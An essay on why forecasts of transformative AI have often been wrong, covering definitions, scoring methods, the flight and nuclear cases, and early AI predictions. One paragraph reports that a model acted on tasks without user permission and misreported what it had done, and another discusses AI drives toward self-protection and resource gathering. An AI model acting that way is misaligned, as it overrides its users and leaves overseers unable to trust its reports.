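# Forecasts of transformative AI: why they have so often been wrong, and how to tell hype from serious warning

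## What counts as a wrong forecast

Transformative AI usually means artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company executives, philosophers and professional forecasters have predicted dates for it, or for something like it, since the 1950s, and governments and investors now act on those dates. The record is poor both for forecasts that promised too much too soon and for those that dismissed what soon arrived. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In another field, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic energy in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran.

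Those two misses are easy to identify, but most are harder. Anyone measuring how often such statements fail first has to decide what kind of statement each one was, what its words meant at the time, who judges the outcome, and how many outcomes it takes to show that a probability was wrong.

### Forecasts, promises and warnings

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. A promise is a seller's plan to ship a product with certain abilities by a certain date. A warning describes a harm that may happen unless someone acts. The same executive can make all three, and newspapers tend to report them in the same tone.

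Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made similar distinctions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorted them into dated timelines, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the problems AI projects would meet. A promise is close to what they call a plan, a claim that a scheme will work if someone carries it out.

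A dated forecast fails when its date passes and the event has not happened. A promise can fail for reasons other than technical limits, because the person making it also controls part of the outcome. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, according to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission and did not always report properly what it had done. The model already existed and ran, so the missed launch is not evidence of slow technical progress. A seller can also nominally keep a promise by shipping something weaker under the promised name.

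Warnings are hard to score when people act on them. If an engineer says that a bridge may fall unless the council repairs it, and the council repairs it, the bridge's survival does not count against her, because her claim was about what would happen without repairs. Prediction markets have the same difficulty with conditional questions, such as "If this party wins, will the stock market crash?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a market has to refund the bets when the condition is not met. Similarly, a warning that people heeded counts as neither a hit nor a miss, and the only way to judge it is to examine the argument that the harm would otherwise have happened.

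A forecast that something could happen should also be judged differently from a forecast that it very likely will. Armstrong and his co-authors examined the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems built for almost any goal would come to protect themselves and gather resources. They split it into a weak claim, that such a system *could* develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it *very likely would*. They found good support for the weak claim but several unproven assumptions behind the strong one, and concluded that the argument worked much better as a warning than as a statement of what must happen. Because the weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false, critics can't dismiss it by refuting the strong claim, and campaigners can't rely on it alone to establish the strong claim.

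### Transformative AI, HLMI and AGI

The name of the event causes as much trouble as the type of claim. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives two definitions of transformative AI. The rough one is AI that brings about a change in society comparable to, or bigger than, the farming or industrial revolutions. The detailed one accepts any of several developments, such as systems that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.

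The rough definition describes an effect, while that clause of the detailed one describes a capability, and Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other. If such systems exist in 2035 but law and habit keep most employers from using them, a forecaster who named 2035 would be right under the detailed definition and wrong under the rough one. Even the rough definition is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to" the industrial revolution would mean in practice. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

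Surveys of researchers mostly use a different term, HLMI, which usually stands for "high-level machine intelligence" but sometimes for "human-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, defined HLMI as existing when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and later surveys kept this wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a fuller version, which told respondents to leave out tasks that require being human, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A forecast of HLMI could therefore come true even if no one loses a job that year.

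The 2017 survey also asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put an even chance of this 122 years away, much later than their date for HLMI, even though one would expect the two dates to be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when the survey was repeated in 2023, the even-chance date for HLMI had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the date for full automation had moved by 48 years.

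In a 2016 study of AI timelines, Luke Muehlhauser showed that definitions of HLMI can vary in many ways. He defined it as a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. A machine could meet that definition and still be far too expensive for any employer to replace workers with it. He suggested that someone worried about jobs might instead ask about 70 per cent of occupations, with a year's training, at human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. He suspected that published forecasts using the same term had been about radically different things.

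Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the loosest of the terms. In broad use it means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but the definitions part company quickly:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018, as Infobae reports it, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent on ten equally weighted components of human cognition, with 100 per cent as AGI.
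- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already qualified, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Suppose someone forecast in 2018 that AGI would arrive by September 2026. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's reading, which Musser sets out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the forecast came true three years before its deadline. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would also have judged it correct, since he launched the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. But ARC Prize, the foundation on whose test the model had just set a record, wrote the same day that it was not claiming AGI. If the forecaster meant HLMI, the forecast was wrong, because no machine yet does every job unaided and more cheaply than people. Jensen Huang, the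 head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI has arrived, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition or a test.

A forecasting question's title can also change while its criteria stay the same. The forecasting platform Metaculus once had a question titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question that now has the same number is Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its criteria require one system that can, among other things, pass a demanding Turing test, score 90 per cent on a set of common-sense language puzzles and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of an American school-leaving exam. Many people would call such a system useful but not AGI, so a headline based on the old title overstated what was being forecast.

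A later, clearer example is the White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one until the administration proposes its own definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A forecast of superintelligence for 2026 has so far been wrong in Bostrom's sense, but it would count as correct under the order's usage.

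### Keeping score

Resolving a forecast means judging it right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance. The rule has to state the event, the deadline and who decides. Without such a rule, the forecaster usually ends up as the judge. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers to judge, with two years' grace. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, which counted the predictions differently, rated 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 as correct.

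A flat prediction is either right or wrong, but a forecast of 70 per cent is compatible with either outcome. Readers can instead check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about seven in ten of them occur. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent than their record justifies.

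The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far probability forecasts were from what happened. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect and lower is better. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance and six of them happen, each of those six adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the other four adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30 and the average 0.33. The table compares that with the scores of two less confident forecasters on the same ten events.

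| Probability stated each time | Cost of each event that happened (6) | Cost of each event that did not (4) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident forecaster was right six times out of ten but still scored worse than someone who gave every event a 50 per cent chance. The score squares each error, so one miss at 90 per cent adds as much to the total as 81 hits. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the events were independent and each really had a 90 per cent chance, six or fewer would happen only about once in eighty such sets. If eight had happened, ten forecasts would be too few to show overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster does that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

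The 60 per cent forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because giving every event the same probability doesn't show which six will happen. Discrimination is the separate skill of telling events that will happen from those that won't, and Metaculus (2026) lists it with accuracy and calibration among the things it evaluates when scoring AI forecasters. Discrimination gets worse the further ahead people forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their discrimination at 300 days was about as reliable as that of ordinary forecasters at 60 days. Forecasts of transformative AI commonly look decades ahead.

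### Kinds of error

Simon's forecast was too early, since the date passed without the machines he predicted. Rutherford's forecast of "never" was too late. Errors of timing get the most attention because they can be checked against a date, but some take longer to discover than others. A forecast of 2030 is proved wrong as soon as the event happens in 2026, whereas a forecast of 2060 for something that happens in 2100 can look reasonable for another generation.

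A forecaster can also be right about a capability and wrong about its effect. Someone might have predicted that software would translate everyday documents well by 2020 and that translators would therefore have no work. These claims should be scored separately. Otherwise, an admirer can call the forecast right because the software works, while a critic can call it wrong because translators still have jobs. The survey instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption is meant to separate the two, but a newspaper reader who sees "machines will do every task by 2047" can't tell that respondents were given that instruction.

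Some statements are too vague to score. Armstrong and his co-authors mention a paper that forecast an "Omega point" for AI in 2040, which leaves the reader to work out what would and would not count as one. In the Kurzweil exercise, 11 per cent of the verdicts were that the statement could not be classified. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman's fuller remark at the Astra launch, that people looking back in a couple of years would place the creation of AGI at "about this time" and that it "might be about this model". It is hard to think of an event that would contradict him. Such vagueness should count against forecasters, because they can later claim success for a statement that nobody can mark wrong.

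### Why one quiet decade does not refute a 10 per cent warning

In the same 2016 essay, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. That window closes in May 2036. If nothing transformative has happened by then, that alone won't show he was wrong, although people will say he was. A 10 per cent forecast implies a 90 per cent chance that nothing transformative happens in that time.

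A quiet twenty years would barely distinguish Karnofsky's forecast from that of a rival who had said 1 per cent. That outcome had a 90 per cent chance on Karnofsky's lowest figure and a 99 per cent chance on the rival's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the event had occurred, the ratio would have been ten to one in Karnofsky's favour. Because a quiet period counts so little against a low-probability warning, someone who never faces a larger test can keep issuing such warnings for a lifetime.

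Warnings can also be tested as a set. If someone gives fifty separate warnings, each at 10 per cent and each with a rule for resolution, about five of the harms should occur. If none does, that is evidence that the warner overstated the risk, since with independent events it would happen by chance only about once in two hundred times. If fifteen occur, the probabilities were too low. The number of harms that occur is more informative than the average score. If exactly five of the fifty occur, the warner's Brier score is 0.09, and a sceptic who said "zero" every time gets 0.10. The scores are close even though the sceptic declared five real events impossible.

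A tally of how many warnings came true is informative only if it is limited to warnings that nobody acted on and those warnings are reasonably independent. If people acted on a warning and the harm didn't happen, the tally would count it as a false alarm, even though the warning was never tested. Fifty warnings about the same model, or fifty that all rest on one assumption about how fast capabilities will grow, will be right or wrong together, so they count for little more than one.

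## Dismissals of flight and nuclear energy, 1901 to 1942

People who distrust expert scepticism about new technology often cite powered flight and nuclear energy, which prominent sceptics dismissed only a few years before they arrived. Some of those sceptics were among the most capable people in their field, and some had good arguments.

### Flight

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. They had just had a bad season at Kitty Hawk, where their glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. The brothers flew in 1903. The story is weak evidence of what Wright seriously expected, because he told it from memory seven years later to explain why he had given up making predictions.

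The astronomer Simon Newcomb explained his doubts about flying machines in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 and *The Independent* in October 1903. He argued that doubling every dimension of a machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so one large enough to carry a man would need some new metal or some new force. His geometry was correct, but lift also rises with the square of the airspeed, and a large machine does not have to keep the proportions of a small one. Newcomb also thought that a flying machine would drop as soon as it stopped moving forward, but Otto Lilienthal had landed gliders many times in the 1890s.

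On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that a working one would take between one million and ten million years to develop. The writer based the figure on a joking comparison with the time evolution takes to give a bird wings. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The writer was mostly mocking Langley, but also inferred far too much from one failed machine.

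### What Rutherford said

The dismissal of nuclear energy is better documented. Rutherford made his 1933 remark after thirty years of speculation about atomic energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces this speculation from the discovery of radioactivity. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the earth. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected this to happen later than travel to the moon.

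The excitement grew in 1932, when John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, used a machine to split the nuclei of lithium atoms. One newspaper foresaw the end of irksome manual labour. Rutherford disliked such talk, and he said so on 11 September 1933 at the British Association for the Advancement of Science's meeting in Leicester. Badash and his co-authors quote him as saying that anyone who claimed that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

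Most popular versions of the quotation leave out the words about present means and knowledge. The website Today in Science History credits *The Times* of 12 September with a version in which "anyone who expects a source of power from transformation of these atoms" is talking moonshine. A day later, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, presented this judgement about the methods of 1933 as a finding about nature. In its still shorter version, experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

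Rutherford had a sound physical argument about those methods. Cockcroft and Walton fired protons at lithium, and each nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), much more energy than one proton carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons went past without splitting anything. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts direct hits at roughly one in a million. In a 1936 lecture, Rutherford gave a success rate for protons on lithium of one in a hundred million. If each proton starts with 1 MeV, the experimenter uses 100 million MeV to release 17, or about six million times as much energy as the reactions produce. Even with one hit in a million, the ratio would be nearly 60,000 to one.

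Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting birds in the dark where there were few birds. The Associated Press found three American scientists who agreed with Rutherford, including the physicist Isidor Rabi, and two who were less sure. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who built particle accelerators, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and intended to keep trying. Rutherford is still right on this narrow question, since no power station has ever generated energy by firing protons at lithium.

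Historians disagree about whether Rutherford meant anything broader. John Jenkin, a historian of science, has argued that the famous remark is a poor guide to what Rutherford really thought, and some evidence supports him. Around 1930 Rutherford privately told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this for a serious intuition, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to rule out that Rutherford was only making conversation. In the 1936 lecture Rutherford also said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy.

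But the dropped qualification does not fully excuse Rutherford. His biographer A. S. Eve printed another passage from the Leicester address, in which Rutherford said of controlling atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". That forecast had no time limit, and it was wrong. He seems to have made a correct claim about known methods and an incorrect one about all future methods in the same speech, and newspapers reported the two as one.

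### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring to escape the Nazis, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later recalled that experts who declared things impossible irritated him, and he began to wonder how Rutherford might be wrong. He thought of the answer while crossing a street at Southampton Row. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September, the day after the speech, but Szilard's recollections from the 1960s don't give an exact date, and historians have questioned the September date.

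His idea depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified at Cambridge the year before. A neutron has about the mass of a proton but no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and even a slow one can get in. This solved Rutherford's problem of hitting the target, but it did not reduce the energy required, because physicists had to make neutrons by bombarding other materials with charged particles, which was as wasteful as before.

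Szilard's second step dealt with the energy needed to produce neutrons. If an element's nucleus gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the experimenter would have to supply only the first. That neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If each round also released energy, the energy used to produce the first neutron would hardly matter.

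In a real lump of material, some neutrons escape through the surface and impurities absorb others. Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another, which engineers now call *k*. If *k* is 1.1, a hundred neutrons grow to more than 11,000 after fifty rounds, and if it is 0.9, less than one is left on average. At exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. A large lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface than a small one, so the reaction dies out below a minimum amount, called the critical mass.

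Szilard brought a different idea to his first meeting with Rutherford. According to Badash and colleagues, he proposed a two-stage process in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would then split lithium. Both stages depended on the rare hits that Rutherford had spent years measuring, and the scheme could not have worked. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been thrown out of Rutherford's office, but if so, it was over this flawed proposal.

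### The 1934 patent

In March 1934 Szilard began applying for British patents on his ideas. He completed the main one in April 1935 and arranged for the government to keep it secret, because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities. The patent stated the principle of a chain reaction carried by neutrons and described how to use heat from the reacting material to run a turbine. However, Szilard did not know of any material that would react this way, and the examples he offered were wrong.

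One of them used two elements in turn:

- carbon-12 + a double neutron → carbon-13 + a single neutron
- beryllium-9 + a single neutron → beryllium-8 + a double neutron

Each reaction uses up one particle and produces one, so the chain never grows. The chain also requires double neutrons, bound pairs of neutrons that nobody had observed. Even if they had existed as Szilard imagined, the two reactions together would have released about 3.3 MeV, around a sixtieth of the energy released by splitting one uranium nucleus.

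A second example did allow the number of neutrons to grow. A beryllium-9 nucleus absorbs a neutron and turns into beryllium-8 and two free neutrons. But each reaction consumes about 1.67 MeV, so the incoming neutron needs at least that much energy, and the two that come out share whatever is left. Within a few rounds, no neutron is fast enough to continue the process.

Szilard's mistake came partly from an error in the published mass of helium, which the physicist Hans Bethe later found. The wrong figure made a beryllium nucleus seem heavy enough to break apart into two helium nuclei and a neutron and release energy. Szilard had come closer to the truth in his March 1934 application. One passage discussed chain reactions carried by ordinary neutrons alone and gave uranium and thorium as examples of elements that might be unstable enough, but he removed it from the final version.

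The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes from the patent that a physicist of 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it, and could even have thought Szilard a bit of a crank. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, and he relied on particles that might not exist. In Wellerstein's view, the patent did not describe a bomb, or really even a reactor. Its value was that Szilard had already thought through the consequences when evidence of such an element appeared.

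Another student of Szilard's work objected that this judges the patent by later knowledge. Nuclear physics was confused in 1934, and physicists of the time would not have thought double neutrons absurd, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920, in the same talk in which he predicted the single neutron. Wellerstein replied that speculating about such particles was respectable, but claiming a patent on a process that needed them was odd.

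The objection shows that Szilard was no crank, but it does not make the patent's design more convincing. It was reasonable to dismiss the patent, but refusing a cheap test of the underlying idea is harder to defend. Szilard wanted about £2,000 to have someone test all 92 elements for the behaviour he was looking for. The chemist Michael Polanyi thought the experiment worth doing. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed, and the physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck in England with such fantastic ideas. Someone who thought beryllium hopeless could still have paid for the search, because it did not depend on beryllium.

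Szilard himself nearly gave up. In the last days of 1938, after ruling out the element indium, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent.

### Fission

Four years earlier, in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had begun bombarding uranium with neutrons, splitting its nuclei without knowing it. They found several new radioactive substances, which they and others took for elements heavier than uranium. Meitner and Frisch explained the mistake in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939). Chemists had always assumed that the products must lie close to uranium in the periodic table, because nobody had seen a nucleus lose more than a small fragment.

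In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of the supposed heavy products was barium, whose nucleus is little more than half the size of uranium's. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how this could happen by picturing the nucleus as a drop of liquid. A neutron could make the drop wobble until it stretched, narrowed in the middle and broke in two. The two pieces would fly apart with about 200 MeV of energy.

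Physicists had predicted the neutrino and the Higgs boson long before anyone detected them, but they did not foresee fission in the same way. Pearson (2015) calls it "totally unexpected" in *On the belated discovery of fission*. That is very nearly true, although the German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that Fermi's uranium might be breaking into large pieces. Hardly anyone followed up her suggestion. When Frisch told Niels Bohr about the discovery, Bohr struck his forehead and called himself and his colleagues fools for not having seen it. In Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

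Szilard, who was by then in New York, reacted quickly. On 25 January 1939 he wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss about a "very sensational" development, in a letter quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*. The next day he cabled London to say that he wanted to keep his patent after all.

### Fermi's 10 per cent

Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus gives off the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject in case it helped Germany. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed this to him around 1 February 1939.

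*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the well-known exchange that followed. The piece appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Rabi asked Fermi what he had meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a figure, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

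That retelling skips from Szilard's 1933 idea to Fermi's answer, as if Fermi had been reacting to the idea alone. By the dates Badash and colleagues give, he had known about fission for some weeks, and the open question was how many neutrons fission released. His 10 per cent therefore looks more like an estimate about a measurement nobody had yet made than instinctive disbelief. The chain reaction did turn out to be possible, but one such miss cannot show that Fermi was badly calibrated.

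Rabi argued, without disputing the number, that a one-in-ten chance of something so dangerous was reason enough to act. Szilard later recalled a similar disagreement with Fermi. He said they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

Fermi wanted to protect the open publication of results, which physicists valued highly, and Szilard was asking them to suspend it because of an effect that might not exist. Szilard was worried about what would happen if the effect did exist and German physicists read about it. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris ignored the request not to publish and reported in *Nature* on 22 April 1939 that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within a week, officials and scientists in Berlin had met and decided to obtain all the uranium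 in Germany. This gave Szilard's worry some support, although Germany never built a bomb.

If Anyone Builds It gives Fermi great credit for changing his mind before the technology existed. He did, but he had more evidence to consider than Rabi's reply. Badash and colleagues report that Szilard and Teller persuaded him in March, after experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons. The true average is about 2.5 neutrons per fission. Many physicists had hoped the number would be too low to sustain a chain reaction. If it had been, few people today would remember Szilard's warning or Fermi's answer to it.

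Even after that, good physicists misjudged what would come next. In April 1939 Bohr argued that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, for a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. The letter Szilard drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt that August suggested a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, where others had been thinking of tons.

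Fermi instead used natural uranium, which is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Slow neutrons are best at splitting the small remainder, so he stacked the uranium among bricks of very pure graphite, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. On 2 December 1942, under a grandstand in Chicago, his team brought such a pile to a self-sustaining reaction and then shut it down. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes this as a quantitative experiment in which Fermi chose each cautious step.

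Beryllium and indium failed as candidate materials for Szilard's chain reaction, and Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles before one sustained the reaction. The American Nuclear Society therefore oversimplifies when it claims that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it.

### The dismissals that nobody remembers

The nuclear case closely fits the view that experts judge the known routes to a technology well and go wrong only because they can't foresee an unknown one. Badash and colleagues point out that even the optimists of the 1920s and 1930s were counting on better versions of known processes. Vernadsky was right that atomic energy would come, but he knew no more than Rutherford did about how. Rutherford's knowledge of physics made him an excellent judge of a machine someone described, but it helped him much less in predicting what someone else might discover.

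The Wrights achieved flight with wings, a light engine and a better method of control, and needed no new metal, force or law of nature. In 1901 Wilbur Wright, who knew that approach as well as anyone, thought it would take fifty years. So even when no new discovery is needed, an expert can misjudge how quickly ordinary improvements will add up.

Two cases are a poor basis for a rule, particularly when people picked them because the sceptics were wrong. Suppose that experts dismiss 200 proposals, rightly in 190 cases and wrongly in ten. Someone who later compiles a list of failed predictions will include the ten and leave out the rest, because machines that never worked don't make interesting stories. Readers of the list will see experts fail every time, although the experts were wrong in only 5 per cent of cases.

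Many dismissals of nuclear claims were similarly correct. In January 1933 Arno Brasch, of the University of Berlin, was hopeful about breaking up atoms with high voltages drawn from lightning on a Swiss mountain, but the method never became a source of power. Radium lamps are not used on bicycles either. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, warned in 1903 that a suitable detonator might set off the whole earth. The physicist Robert Millikan attacked that fear, and when it returned in 1939, Wendell Furry of Harvard called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". Both were right about this, but Millikan was wrong to add that people were powerless to do any titanic physical damage.

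People remember successful forecasters just as selectively. Wells's 1914 novel had a scientist solve the problem of releasing atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard, by his own account, thought of the chain reaction. Admirers still quote that date, but they have less reason to quote 1956, the year Wells chose for an atomic war that did not happen.

To learn how often expert dismissals fail, researchers would have to collect them before the outcomes are known and then score every one. The same goes for the promises that experts dismissed.

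## Forecasts of human-level AI, 1955 to 2005

Unlike Rutherford, who was judging other people's hopes when he dismissed atomic power, the founders of AI research were forecasting the results of their own work, and they usually expected too much too soon. Their forecasts gave the field a reputation for hype that it still has. Much of that reputation is deserved, but some of it is based on quotations that people repeat out of context or that a journalist may have invented.

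### The founders' dates

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how machines might use language, form concepts and improve themselves, but predicted only a "significant advance" on one or more of these problems.

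Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, which seems harsh given the proposal's wording, but they also think those predictions would have looked like the most reliable available at the time. The organisers knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and they had a record of solving hard problems by building simple models and improving them. They seem to have assumed that the same approach would work for intelligence. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected a machine like that to think was also assuming that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary.

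Herbert Simon went much further in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he made four forecasts for the next ten years. He warned that working examples of such machines were still very few. The examples included a program that learned to tell O from A, one that played a "pretty fair" game of checkers, and the Logic Theorist, which he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had written to find proofs in symbolic logic.

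The table lists these forecasts and others that Muehlhauser traced to their original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). I. J. Good was a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker.

| Made in | By | Forecast | Latest date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
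| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A program solved a well-known open problem in 1996 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | Simon claimed success |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Simon claimed success, apart from the word "most" |
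| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1989 | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence in our lifetime | Minsky died in 2016 | They had not |
| 1962 | Good | A machine sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
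| 1967 | Minsky | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | Missed |

Simon defended his 1957 forecasts in *Omni Interview* (Stewart, 1994), saying that all but the chess one had come true within ten years. But by then he had softened two of them. In one case, he remembered predicting that a computer would prove a significant theorem, but the 1957 forecast was that it would both discover and prove a new one. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post from 1997, gives the outcome of that forecast as the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that a program settled in 1996, but a human mathematician had proposed the result the program proved.

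Similarly, "considerable aesthetic value" had become "aesthetic interest". Simon had played recordings to several musicians without telling them what the music was, and they found it interesting. But with the softer wording, the forecast had come true before he made it. The University of Illinois computer that produced the music was already composing when he gave the speech, and he told the audience that a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting.

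Simon admitted to Stewart that his chess forecast was off by a factor of four and said it would take forty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the speech. Simon blamed the delay on too little effort on computer chess. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a colleague recalls that Simon thought such predictions galvanised the field. If that was one of his aims, he had a reason to prefer early dates.

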